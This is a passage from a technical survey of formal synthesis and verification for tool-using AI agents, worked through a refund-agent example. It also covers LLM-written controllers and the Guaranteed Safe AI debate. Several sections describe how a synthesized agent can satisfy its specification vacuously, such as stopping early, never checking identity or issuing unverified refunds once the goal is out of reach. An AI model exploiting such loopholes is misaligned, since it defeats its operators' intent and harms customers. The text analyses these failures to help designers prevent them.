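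When goals conflict, a designer may want to know which combinations the agent can still guarantee. Testing every subset separately soon becomes impractical, because n goals have 2ⁿ subsets. Weinhuber and colleagues instead run a single backward computation over pairs (s, C), where s is a state and C is a set of goals that the agent can guarantee together from s. Without the limit on failed checks, the refund agent has two such sets that cannot be enlarged. It can guarantee precedence and response by not refunding, which most designers would choose, or response and existence by refunding without a successful check.

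The symbolic version adds only one Boolean variable per goal. The reported speedups over testing subsets reach two orders of magnitude, but in the table of representative results, the hundredfold gains are on problems that the older method already solved in under 20 milliseconds. On games with more than ten million states, the speedup was between 1.6 and 9.3 times, which is still useful. For example, one robot-navigation problem with 17 goals and about 100 million states took 17 minutes instead of 47.

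Decision diagrams don't always stay small, however. Cao and colleagues tested their methods for partly achievable specifications on 1,145 competition problems with up to 50 conjuncts and found that the diagram for the set of target states can be very large, which makes each operation on it slow.

### Language models that write controllers

A synthesis algorithm produces a controller that is correct by construction. The alternative is to guess a controller and then prove it correct with a *model checker*, a program that examines every possible execution of a finite-state system. For the refund rules, the checker runs the controller and the automaton side by side and looks for a loop of calls and permitted results that never passes through an accepting state. If there is no such loop, the controller wins. The proof doesn't depend on where the guess came from, so a language model can supply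 it.

Two studies from 2026 tried this on problems from the annual reactive synthesis competition, which use LTL on infinite traces and so are harder in some respects than the LTLf problems above. Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, gave GPT-5 one attempt at each of 433 realizable problems, at medium reasoning and with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. It solved 229 when it wrote controllers in the model checker's input language, but only 150 in a lower-level circuit format. The symbolic tool ltlsynt solved 396, in an average of 4.6 seconds. Only 40 of GPT-5's 204 failures in the better format were controllers that the checker proved wrong. The model ran out of tokens on 72 problems and made syntax errors on 51, and the checker ran out of time on the other 41.

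*Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports a much better result with a newer model and a feedback loop. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, wrote controllers in the hardware language Verilog. When the model checker found an execution that broke the specification, GPT-5.5 received the counterexample and tried again, up to twice. It solved 1,392 of 1,586 problems at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of feedback. The best symbolic tool in the 2025 competition had solved 1,297. Feedback helped Gemini 3.1 Pro more, raising its total from 1,193 to 1,355. Reasoning before answering made the biggest difference, since GPT-5.5 solved only 123 problems without reasoning tokens.

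The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. *Natural Synthesis* lists the earlier GPT-5 result as 229 out of 1,586, although Egolf and colleagues attempted only 433 of those problems. The newer study also gave its models more tokens and a more convenient output language. Its symbolic baseline may be a little weak too. According to *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026), ltlsynt won in 2025 only because of a technical defect in its rival SemML, which finished two problems behind. *SemML 2.0* (2026) reports that the new version of SemML was on average 13 times faster than ltlsynt at producing Mealy machines on problems where at least one tool needed two minutes or more. ltlsynt remains much faster on easy problems. None of this obviously closes a gap of 170 problems, and language models now look like serious competitors on this benchmark.

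A controller that passes the model checker has the same guarantee as one from a synthesis algorithm, though the guarantee does not extend to the language model that wrote it. A failed attempt does not show that no controller exists, because a better guess might have succeeded. *Natural Synthesis* partly addresses this by letting the model write a strategy for the environment when it predicts that no controller exists. The model checker can verify that strategy too, and 752 of the 1,392 problems solved at the first attempt were solved this way.

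The study also included 57 families of specifications that call for a controller that works for any number of connected clients. No algorithm can solve this problem in general, or even check every proposed answer. The model checker could therefore only test individual sizes, up to the largest in the competition, and correctness at larger sizes remains unproved. The refund game has a small version of the same difficulty. If the environment may fail up to k checks, then checking until one succeeds, refunding and confirming takes at most k + 3 calls. A short induction proves this for every k, whereas a model checker for finite games has to take one value of k at a time.

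## How an episode ends and how long it may last

A winning strategy eventually produces a trace that satisfies the formula, but the definition of winning sets no deadline. Real agents usually have one, because the software that runs them stops after a certain number of calls. A user may also close the chat, or a server may crash, before the agent has finished. The guarantee that synthesis must provide therefore depends on who or what ends the episode, and when.

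### Finite and bounded

A *finite* guarantee means only that the trace will satisfy the formula at some step, which may differ between sequences of environment moves. With a *bounded* guarantee, the trace will satisfy the formula within the same number of steps, B, for every sequence. A step limit H is stricter because the designer chooses H in advance.

For a plain LTLf formula, if a finite guarantee is possible, so is a bounded one. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) proves that every realizable formula has a bounded winning strategy, and that B can be the number of states in the automaton. That number can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so it may be too large to be a useful deadline.

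Any winning strategy that stops as soon as the formula is true has a maximum episode length. Its unfinished histories form a tree with finitely many branches at each step, because the environment has finitely many moves. If there were no maximum, the tree would be infinite and, by König's lemma, would contain an infinite branch. The formula would never become true along that branch, so the strategy would not be winning. The maximum may still be far larger than necessary, for example if a refund agent looks up a thousand orders before its first check.

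This argument fails under some assumptions about the environment. Suppose the designer assumes only that an identity check will eventually succeed if the agent keeps trying, instead of assuming that at most two checks fail. The agent can still win by checking until one succeeds. But for every B, the environment may fail the first B checks and pass the next one, so no bound exists. The assumption excludes the infinite branch, on which every check fails. Camacho and colleagues prove the same point with an agent that must wait for a signal and knows only that it will eventually come.

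### A step limit when the agent ends the episode

If the agent decides when to stop, it can guarantee that it will finish within H calls if and only if the start state's distance from acceptance is at most H. If the distance is greater than H, every call has a permitted result that leaves the agent too far from acceptance for the remaining calls, so the environment can keep the formula false throughout the episode.

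The refund agent starts at distance 5, meaning it needs five calls in the worst case. With H = 4, no strategy guarantees success, because the first two checks may fail, and if the third succeeds, the agent has time to refund but not to confirm. With H = 5, the agent can guarantee success but has no spare calls. If it looks up an order before its first check, it has four calls left and still needs five in the worst case. With H = 6, it has one spare call.

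The slack at any moment is the number of steps left (the *step budget*) minus the current distance. With H = 5, a successful first check leaves a budget of four and a distance of two, so the agent has two spare calls. A filter can compare the budget with the distance to decide which calls to allow.

The count also depends on whether stopping takes a step. *Multi-Property Synthesis* uses a separate "done" action. If that action counts towards the limit, the refund agent needs H = 6, with no steps to spare. Camacho and colleagues instead attach an "end" signal to the last action. An agent that moves first can do this safely only if the result of its last call doesn't matter. This is true of a confirmation here but would not be true of an identity check.

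An explicit ending also makes a strategy easier to verify. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) compares strategies that stop with strategies that keep running after satisfying the formula. Both kinds are equally hard to synthesize, but checking a strategy is exponentially harder if it never stops.

A designer could instead write the limit into the formula. For example, ¬X X X X X true rules out a sixth step. A limit of 100 would need a hundred nested operators and an automaton that counts steps, whereas comparing the distance with H needs neither. For deadlines on individual duties, *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications (Full Version)* (2023) adds operators with numerical bounds, which express nothing new but keep the formula short.

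A limit of four calls may still be acceptable if the designer knows how often checks fail. *Unraveling tensor structures in correct-by-design controller synthesis* (2025) uses a step-by-step computation, similar to the one for games, to find the probability of reaching acceptance within k steps. Suppose each identity check succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. In four calls, the agent can make two checks, a refund and a confirmation, so it succeeds with probability 0.99. A fifth call allows a third check, which raises the probability to 0.999.

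### Episodes of fixed length

Some episodes last exactly H calls, whatever the agent does. Only the trace at step H then counts, and satisfying the formula earlier doesn't help unless it is still true at the end. Let Bₖ be the set of states from which the agent can guarantee acceptance after exactly k more steps. The computation starts at the end of the episode and works backwards:

B₀ = F

Bₖ₊₁ = {s : for some Y, every permitted X gives δ(s, Y ∪ X) ∈ Bₖ}

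As before, F is the set of accepting states, Y is the agent's move and X is the environment's. The agent can win if the start state is in B_H. If the agent chooses when to stop, the winning sets never shrink, because each round keeps the states already found. Here a round doesn't automatically keep those states, so a state can be winning with three steps left and losing with four.

The refund agent needs H to be at least 5 in this case too. If it finishes early, it can spend the remaining calls looking up orders. But its strategy must track how many calls remain, because it can safely make and confirm another refund with two calls left but not with one.

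Other rules become impossible to guarantee when the length is fixed. Suppose the customer complains at most once and the agent must reply at a later step, written G(complaint → X F reply). An agent that can end the episode needs at most two calls, because it can stop if its first call brings no complaint, and otherwise reply and then stop. If the episode always lasts six calls, or any other fixed number, the customer can complain after the last one, when the agent has no call left for a reply.

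### Episodes that can end at any step

If the user or a crash can end the episode at any step, any prefix of the trace could be the whole trace, so every prefix must satisfy the formula φ. *LTLf synthesis under environment specifications for reachability and safety properties* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) uses ∀φ for this requirement and ∃φ for the usual one, that some prefix satisfies φ.

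The game for ∀φ is a *safety game*, in which the agent must stay in accepting states forever. The algorithm starts with all the accepting states and removes those from which the agent cannot guarantee to stay in the set:

Z₀ = F

Zᵢ₊₁ = Zᵢ ∩ {s : for some Y, every permitted X gives δ(s, Y ∪ X) ∈ Zᵢ}

(The start state also counts as safe, because LTLf doesn't evaluate an empty trace. If later steps can lead back to the start state, the algorithm needs a separate copy of it for the beginning.)

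The full refund rules are unrealizable under ∀φ. The first call alone would have to satisfy the duty to make a refund, but the agent may not refund before a successful check. Suppose the designer drops that duty and keeps the other two rules:

(¬refund W verified) ∧ G(refund → F confirm)

This specification is realizable, but only by an agent that never makes a refund. Making a refund before a successful check breaks the first rule, and if the agent waits until after the check, the episode may end as soon as it makes the refund, with the confirmation still outstanding. A synthesis tool would report that the specification is realizable and return a strategy that can check identities and look up orders indefinitely, so a designer who read only that report would not notice that the agent never makes refunds.

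Merging the refund and the confirmation into a single call solves it. *Refund* and *confirm* then hold at the same step, and F confirm is true at that step because F includes the current step. The agent can check identity and then make the merged call, satisfying both rules at every step.

For the merged call to work in practice, the tool must also complete both actions or neither. Several recent systems do this with transactions, an idea from databases. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole bounded run as one unit that takes effect only if the run meets the task's conditions. *Cordon* (2026) holds back external effects, checks them together, and only then releases them. If a crash occurs before the release, the customer receives neither a refund nor a confirmation.

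A crash during the release is harder to handle, because payments and emails usually go through different systems. *Atomix* (2026) sorts effects by how far they can be undone. A flight hold is refundable, a hotel booking can be cancelled for a fee, and a confirmation email is irreversible. If the email goes out first, a crash can leave the customer with confirmation of a refund that never happens. Paying first can leave a refund unconfirmed. *Atomix* does not guarantee that every effect occurs exactly once despite crashes. One common solution is to record the refund and a queued email in the same database write and retry the email until it goes out, in which case *Confirm* means only that the email is queued.

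Alternatively, the designer can use the rule G(refund → Xʷ(confirm ∨ Xʷ confirm)), which requires a confirmation within two calls of each refund unless the episode ends first. The agent can then make refunds even if the episode may end at any step. An interrupted episode can still leave the customer without a confirmation, so the merged call is better if every refund needs one.

Aminof and colleagues solve tasks of the form ∃φ₁ ∧ ∀φ₂, in which the agent must achieve a goal φ₁ at some point and obey a restriction φ₂ at every point. Their algorithm first solves the safety game for φ₂, removes the moves that leave its winning region, and then looks for a way to reach φ₁ with the remaining moves. For the refund agent, φ₂ could be the ban on refunding before a successful check, and φ₁ the other two duties. An interruption could then leave a duty unfinished, but the agent would never have issued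 an unauthorized refund. The restriction still applies after the agent reaches its goal, which is useful if the session stays open.

### Guarantees over many episodes

An agent that refunds at most $50 per episode can refund $5,000 over 100 episodes without breaking its rule, because the formula constrains only a single trace and the automaton returns to its start state for the next one. A customer who discovers the limit can split a large claim across many episodes.

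To limit the whole series, the system has to carry some information from one episode to the next. One way is to start the automaton in the state where the previous episode left it. If the automaton tracks a total with a limit of $500 and earlier episodes have used $470, the next episode begins with $30 left. De Giacomo and colleagues treat old goals the same way when a new one arrives partway through a run.

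The next episode may also have rules that start afresh, which the agent must satisfy along with those carried over. This can be impossible even if each set of rules is realizable from its usual start state. For example, an agent that must make at least one refund per episode cannot comply once its total refunds have reached the $500 limit. The designer therefore has to check realizability from the state in which the episode begins.

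Carrying a rule over can also weaken it. If the identity rule carries over, a successful check on Monday permits a refund to a different customer on Tuesday, so this rule should restart with each customer. The duty to confirm should usually carry over. If a crash ends an episode right after a refund, an automaton that restarts no longer records that the confirmation is missing, whereas one that resumes in its old state accepts once the agent makes the confirmation call.

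A total that never resets will eventually block all refunds, so most limits need a period, such as a day. If episodes overlap, two agents may both see that $30 is left and both refund it, which brings the total to $530. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the money before either agent makes a refund. For any one agent, the shared total is part of the environment, because other agents can change it at any time.

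### Specifying runs that never end

A service that handles one customer after another can also be modelled as a single run that never ends. An LTLf formula cannot describe an infinite trace directly, but it can describe each of its finite prefixes. The logic LTLf+, which Aminof and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts one of four quantifiers in front of an LTLf formula to say which prefixes must satisfy it. Designers can then combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*, give the matching condition on the automaton in each case. For the rule φ = G(refund → F confirm), with refunds and confirmations as separate calls, the four versions are:

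| Formula | Prefixes that satisfy φ | Visits to accepting states | Meaning for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃φ | at least one | at least one | At some point, no refund is awaiting confirmation |
| ∀φ | all | every state is accepting | The agent never makes a refund |
| ∀∃φ | infinitely many | infinitely many | The agent eventually confirms every refund |
| ∃∀φ | all but finitely many | only accepting states from some step on | The agent makes finitely many refunds and confirms the last of them |

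A designer of an unending refund service would probably want ∀∃φ for this rule, combined with ∀(¬refund W verified) for the identity check. The quantifier ∀∃ can also express that something keeps happening, which LTLf alone cannot. On a finite trace, G F confirm requires only that the last call be a confirmation, so ∀∃(G F confirm) means that infinitely many prefixes end with one and the agent never stops sending confirmations.

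The same notation can express the different ways an episode ends. De Giacomo and colleagues note that a plain LTLf formula φ is realizable exactly when ∃φ is, so ∃φ covers an agent that ends its own episodes. If the episode can end at any step, the requirement is ∀φ. For an episode of exactly H steps, it is ∃(φ ∧ "there are exactly H steps"). If a customer leaves only after receiving a reply, LTLf+ can require φ only of the prefixes that end with a reply. The agent may then refund and confirm in separate calls, as long as it sends no reply in between. A crash between the two calls could still leave the refund unconfirmed.

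Even ∀∃φ sets no deadline. An agent that confirms each refund a million calls later satisfies it, but the customer never gets a confirmation if the operator shuts the service down before then. A designer who cares about the delay has to include a bound in the formula, as in the two-call rule above.

LTLf+ can express everything that LTL can express about infinite traces. Its advantage is that synthesis still uses automata for finite traces. The algorithm builds one automaton for each quantified formula, runs them side by side, and solves a game whose goal combines the conditions in the table. The worst-case complexity is the same as for finite traces, for both LTLf and pure-past formulas.

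Hausmann and colleagues built the first solvers for these games. One converts the ∃ and ∀ conditions into conditions about infinitely many visits, and the other handles them directly. The direct method is provably more efficient and was often, but not always, faster in their experiments. Specifications that use only ∃ and ∀ are easier to solve. De Giacomo and colleagues solve them in time linear in the size of the combined automaton, and in their tests this took about as long as ordinary LTLf synthesis. These specifications make up 25 of the 55 patterns in a well-known catalogue.

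These methods now also work for existing LTL specifications. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) gives the first translation from LTL to LTLf+. The translation first puts the formula into a normal form, which can make it exponentially longer, and then translates the result in linear time. Converting LTL to an automaton through LTLf+ is still doubly exponential in the worst case, as it is without the extra step.

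LTLf+ has a disadvantage when the designer only wants to verify an existing controller. Aminof and colleagues proved that model checking is EXPSPACE-complete for LTLf+, so it can require exponential memory, whereas polynomial memory is enough for LTL. The pure-past version does not need this extra memory.

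## Assumptions about the environment and limits on what is observed

The refund specification is realizable only because a counter in the game's states limits failed identity checks to two. Designers usually want to write such assumptions as formulas instead, but the obvious way to do this fails on finite traces.

### Assumptions and goals on traces of different lengths

Let *up* be true at a step when the identity service is working. A check succeeds exactly when the agent makes it at such a step. The environment chooses the value of *up* after the agent's call. Suppose the designer no longer trusts the limit of two failures and assumes only that the service will work at some point, written F *up*. If φ stands for the refund rules, the natural formula is F *up* → φ.

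This formula has a winning strategy that designers would not want. The agent checks identity once, then refunds and confirms if the check succeeds or ends the episode if it fails. When the check fails, the trace has a single step, at which *up* is false. Ending the episode before the service has time to recover therefore makes F up false and the implication true, so the agent wins.

Camacho and colleagues found the problem in an example where a robot vacuum cleaner must clean two rooms but may not vacuum a room while the cat is in it. They assume that the cat eventually leaves each room. The robot can satisfy the implication from this assumption to the task by stopping after one step. The cat cannot have been absent from both rooms by then, so the assumption is false and the implication holds. They also prove that the implication can be realizable even when no strategy achieves the task under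 the assumption.

Their remedy is to evaluate the two formulas on traces of different lengths. The assumption applies to the infinite trace that would result if the environment carried on forever, and the goal applies to the finite part before the agent stops. A winning strategy must stop on every infinite trace that satisfies the assumption, and whenever it stops, the finite trace must satisfy the goal. An agent that stops after one failed check now loses, because the service may still come up later.

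The plain implication works for safety assumptions. Such an assumption stays true until the environment breaks it at a definite step, so the agent cannot make it false by stopping early. This requires the designer to use weak next. With strong next, G(up → X up) ("once the service is up, it stays up") is false on any trace that ends while the service is up, so an agent could stop right after a successful check and satisfy the implication without achieving its goal.

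"At most two checks fail" is a safety assumption. If α stands for it, α → φ is realizable, but it has another weakness. After a third failed check, α is false for good and the implication is true whatever the agent does, so the agent may refund without a successful check. A careful designer keeps the ban outside the implication:

(¬refund W verified) ∧ (α → (G(refund → F confirm) ∧ F refund))

This version is also realizable. The agent checks until one check succeeds or three have failed. After a success it refunds, confirms and stops, and after three failures it just stops.

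### Services that recover eventually

Assumptions such as F up need infinite traces because nobody knows how long the agent will have to wait. *LTLf Synthesis with Fairness and Stability Assumptions* (Zhu, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020) studies two common forms. A *fairness* assumption, G F up, means that the service works infinitely often, and a *stability* assumption, F G up, means that from some step on it always works. Both formulas are useful on infinite traces, but on a finite trace each would constrain only the last step.

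Under the fairness assumption, an agent that alternates identity checks with order lookups may never succeed, because the service could be up only during the lookups. The agent has to check at every step until a check goes through. Under the stability assumption, alternating is enough.

A designer can handle general assumptions of this kind by translating everything into LTL on infinite traces, but synthesis is then slower. For these two forms, Zhu and colleagues avoid the translation and keep the ordinary automaton for the goal. With fairness, the environment wins if the service is up infinitely often and the play never reaches an accepting state. The algorithm therefore looks for the largest set of non-accepting states from which the environment can always force another step with the service up without leaving the set. The agent wins from every other state. In their experiments, this method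 solved more problems than standard LTL synthesis, and in less time.

### Winning by breaking the assumption

Even with longer traces, an agent can make the assumption false by its own actions. Suppose the designer writes F verified ("some identity check will succeed") instead of F up. A check can succeed only if the agent makes one. An agent that only looks up orders, forever, never makes a check, so F verified is false on every infinite trace it produces. It therefore counts as winning without ever having to stop or issue a refund.

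Camacho and colleagues describe a subtler case from planning, where the assumptions define each action's effects. If one action opens a door and another closes it, and the agent performs both at once, there may be no next state that satisfies the assumptions. The designer can prevent this by assuming an action's effects only when the agent performs that action alone and its preconditions hold.

The general remedy is to accept only assumptions that the environment can keep whatever the agent does. Aminof and colleagues build this into their definition. An assumption stands for the set of environment strategies that enforce it, this set must not be empty, and the agent's strategy must achieve the task against every member. Against such an environment the assumption stays true, so the agent can satisfy the implication only by achieving its goal. A tool can test an assumption by solving a game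 in which the environment is the player trying to win. The candidates for the refund agent compare as follows:

| Assumption | Can the environment always keep it? | Can the agent achieve its task? | Can a finite trace prove it false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most two checks fail | yes | yes, in at most five calls | yes |
| G F up | yes | yes, with no upper limit on calls | no |
| F G up | yes | yes, with no upper limit on calls | no |
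| F verified | no | "wins" by never checking | no |

Aminof and colleagues solve tasks of the form ∃φ₁ ∧ ∀φ₂ under assumptions of the same form, and the worst-case complexity is no higher than for ordinary LTLf synthesis. For individual Declare patterns, such as the three refund rules, the automata are only polynomial in the size of the formula.

Part of the environment may consist of other agents with their own goals. In *LTL Synthesis under Multi-Agent Environment Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues let the designer assign a goal to each of these agents. The main agent then assumes that every other agent follows some strategy that guarantees its own goal, given what they all assume about the outside world. This is more informative than assuming only that the goals will be met. For example, an approval agent that must guarantee a reply to every request will never make a move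 that puts a reply beyond its control, even if a reply might still have come. Adding these assumptions does not increase the worst-case complexity. However, assuming that other agents follow such strategies is a strong assumption when they are language-model agents, because their learned policies rarely guarantee anything.

### When no strategy wins

If the designer can't justify any assumption about failed checks, there is no winning strategy, but some strategies are better than others. One strategy *dominates* another if it succeeds against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against. It strictly dominates the other if it also succeeds against at least one more. A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy strictly dominates it, and *dominant* if it dominates all others.

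An agent that keeps trying after a failed check succeeds whenever an agent that gives up after one failure does, and it also succeeds when only a later check would succeed. Giving up is therefore not best-effort. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, use this comparison to assign blame. If the second check would have succeeded, the agent that gave up has no excuse for the missing refund, because it had an alternative that was at least as good against every environment.

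The refund agent has no dominant strategy. Its first call could be an identity check or an order lookup. In one possible environment, identity checks succeed only if the first call was a check, and in another they succeed only if it was a lookup, so neither first call works in both. Best-effort strategies always exist, however, and when there are winning strategies, the best-effort strategies are exactly those.

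De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2025), in *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains*, explain what a best-effort strategy does after each history. If the agent can guarantee the goal from there, the strategy guarantees it. If success depends on the environment, the strategy achieves the goal if the environment cooperates. If the goal is out of reach, the strategy may take any legal action.

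A best-effort strategy can be dangerous once the full specification can no longer be satisfied. Suppose the refund agent has ten calls and spends the first eight on checks that fail. It needs three more calls to succeed but has only two, so it can't satisfy all the rules. The strategy may then issue a refund without a successful check, because every remaining option counts equally as failure under the specification.

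The same paper fixes this by arranging goals in tiers, each stricter than the one below. For the refund agent, the lower tier could contain the ban on unverified refunds and the duty to confirm, and the upper tier could add the duty to refund. An *adaptive* strategy always guarantees the highest tier it can and keeps higher tiers achievable where possible. With ten calls, it can check up to eight times, refund and confirm if a check succeeds, and otherwise stop without a refund. The extra computation is modest, growing only quadratically with the number of tiers.

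Cao and colleagues instead give each objective a value and maximize the total in one of three ways. For example, a robot can take a path to Room 1, or a path on which the environment will send it either to Rooms 2 and 3 or to Rooms 4 and 5. *Max-guarantee* synthesis selects the path to Room 1, the only room the robot is guaranteed in advance to reach. *Max-observation* synthesis selects the other path, because the robot will visit two rooms wherever the environment sends it. The *incremental* version also raises its target during the run. If the robot reaches Room 2 and can now guarantee visiting Rooms 4 and 5 as well, it goes to them rather than to Room 3 alone.

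If the rules are weighted equally, these methods don't protect the ban on unverified refunds. When no check is certain to succeed, refunding at once and then confirming satisfies as many rules as never refunding. Weighting the ban at 1 and each duty at 0.3 fixes this, because never refunding then scores 1.3 and an unverified refund 0.6. But unlike best-effort and adaptive strategies, even the incremental version doesn't require the agent to try to check identity. Its definition requires the best guarantee after every history that the strategy can produce, and an agent that never checks never produces a history in which it could guarantee more.

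All three versions are practical on existing benchmarks. Within 300 seconds, Cao and colleagues solved about 90% of the unrealizable competition problems they tested, and the incremental version took little longer than plain max-observation.

### What the agent cannot see

So far the agent has seen every result. Suppose instead that the identity tool sends its result to another department and returns to the agent only a confirmation that the request arrived. Two histories that differ only in that result look the same to the agent, so its strategy must make the same next call after both.

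The standard solution is to play the game on *belief states*, the sets of automaton states in which the agent might be. A belief state is accepting only if every state in it is. With at most two failures, the refund agent's beliefs develop as follows:

| Calls so far | States the agent might be in |
|---|---|
| none | 0a |
| one check | 0b or 1 |
| two checks | 0c or 1 |
| three checks | 1 |
| three checks, refund | 2 |
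| three checks, refund, confirm | 3 |

The agent can still win by checking three times, refunding and confirming. Because it cannot notice an early success, it now needs five calls in every case rather than only in the worst case.

Under the fairness assumption, an agent that sees the result of each check can wait for a success before issuing a refund. Hiding the results makes the task impossible, because "still unverified" remains possible after any number of checks and the agent can never safely issue the refund.

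Hidden information can also increase the number of steps needed in the worst case without making the task impossible. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* gives an example with two inputs, i and u, and an output o. If u is true at the last step, o must equal i at some step. If u is false at the last step, i or o must be true at some step. At each step, the controller sees the observable inputs before it chooses o. If it sees both inputs, it can finish in one step by copying i when u is true and setting o to true otherwise. If u is hidden and i is false, no single value of o works for both values of u, so the controller needs two steps, one to match i and one to make i or o true.

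An automaton with n states can have up to 2ⁿ belief states, but the worst case for synthesis remains doubly exponential in the formula, as with full observation. The tool in that paper builds only the belief states it needs, by progressing the formula for every possible hidden result and joining the resulting formulas with "and".

Belief states do not help when the agent's software reports a result wrongly. If the identity tool returns "success" for an impostor, the agent's belief contains only the wrong state.

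### Probabilities instead of the worst case

Worst-case synthesis treats a service that fails once a year like one that fails every time. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) replaces the environment's free choice with probabilities. For each state s and action a, it gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. To apply an LTLf formula, one runs the automaton alongside the MDP and computes the highest probability V of reaching an accepting state. V is 1 in accepting states, and elsewhere it is the smallest solution of

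V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where each state s now includes the automaton's state.

Suppose again that each identity check independently succeeds with probability 0.9. After a success, the agent can finish for certain, so repeated checking gives V(0) = 0.9 + 0.1 V(0), which means V(0) = 1. The agent therefore succeeds with probability 1, after about 3.1 calls on average, even though the specification is unrealizable against an adversary. The values alone do not determine a good strategy, because an order lookup leads back to state 0, which also has value 1. An agent that picks any action with the highest value could therefore look up orders forever.

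Independence between checks is also a strong assumption. Suppose 1% of customers are impostors who fail every check. The probability of success drops to 0.99, however long the agent tries. After three failures, the chance that the customer is an impostor has risen from 1% to about 91%, so a fourth check is far less likely to succeed than the first. If customers can learn how the agent behaves, no fixed probability describes them well. A designer can combine the two approaches by assigning probabilities to the service's behavior and assuming the worst case for the customer's.

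In practice, the probabilities are usually estimated from data, so they have sampling error. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn a set of possible probabilities that contains the true ones with high confidence, then assume that an adversary picks the worst member of the set at each step. Suppose an operator's records show 900 successes in 1,000 independent checks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true success rate lies between about 0.857 and 0.943 with 95% confidence. An agent with time for two checks then has a guaranteed success probability of about 0.98, rather than the 0.99 calculated from the raw average.

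Their theorems apply to safety formulas in LTL, so they would cover the ban on unverified refunds but not the duty to make a refund. In their experiments, an existing method that treated the estimated probabilities as exact sometimes broke its safety limit, while their method stayed within it and became less restrictive as it received more data. The confidence level still depends on the service continuing to behave as it did when the operator collected the records.

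### When an assumption fails during an episode

A monitor can report that the assumption "at most two checks fail" is false as soon as a third check fails. But no finite number of failures disproves G F up, because the service might always recover later. This is a practical reason to prefer assumptions with explicit limits.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) goes further, with a method that repairs the specification while the agent is running. The method uses GR(1), a fragment of LTL for which synthesis takes only polynomial time. One example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, since pumping could then cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the computed controller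 has no defined behaviour.

The system then pauses the agent. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened, and a synthesis tool checks whether the guarantees can still be achieved. If they cannot, the program weakens the guarantees as well, using the environment's winning strategy as a counterexample. In tests on the mine pump and an Atari game, agents with this system earned nearly the best possible reward and complied perfectly with the logic.

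"Perfectly" refers to the repaired specification, which may be weaker than the original. In the mine, repair has to weaken one of the two guarantees, allowing either a flood or an explosion. The refund agent would face a similar but less serious conflict after a third failed check. Repair could harmlessly drop the duty to refund but not the ban on unverified refunds, so a designer who uses automatic repair should mark the rules it must not change.

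### The dispute over world models

Each of these methods proves something about a model of the environment, and researchers disagree about how far such models can be trusted. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is that powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee would be built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in that model. The paper ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. The lowest level is having no model, followed by an opaque learned simulator. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and provably sound abstractions of physics rank above those. At the top level, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed.

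Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. They add that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

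The proposal looks much better for short episodes than for long ones, because small errors add up quickly. With ε = 0.001, the formula gives a guarantee of 99.5% for a five-call episode but only 37% for a run of 1,000 steps. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000, and the formula can't be used to establish that ε is that small.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that for the physical world they can at best cover rough approximations over short periods. Critics most often cite biology as an example. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body over years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimated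 that acquiring the missing knowledge would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Some replies narrow the claim. Dickson had written that most advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe answered that the approach doesn't depend on this, because the specification can include probabilities of harm. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, said that a safety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the proof would only have to show that a synthesis machine makes nothing else. He said nobody intended to compute which sequences are safe. This is a far easier problem, although it leaves the biological judgement to the board.

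Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model need not be exact as long as it is a sound *overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50" can be true and useful without giving the exact temperature. In the comments on her post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such models are feasible without being vacuous, and said that the approach suits only closed, well-understood domains. Another commenter asked what a sound overapproximation of human psychology would look like.

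For the refund agent, a model that lets identity checks fail any number of times is sound but vacuous, because no strategy can guarantee a refund in it. Limiting the failures to two makes the task realizable, but the limit may be false. A designer who allows more environment behaviors to make a model safer risks making the task unrealizable. Better theorem provers do not remove this trade-off, because they cannot show that a limit holds in reality.

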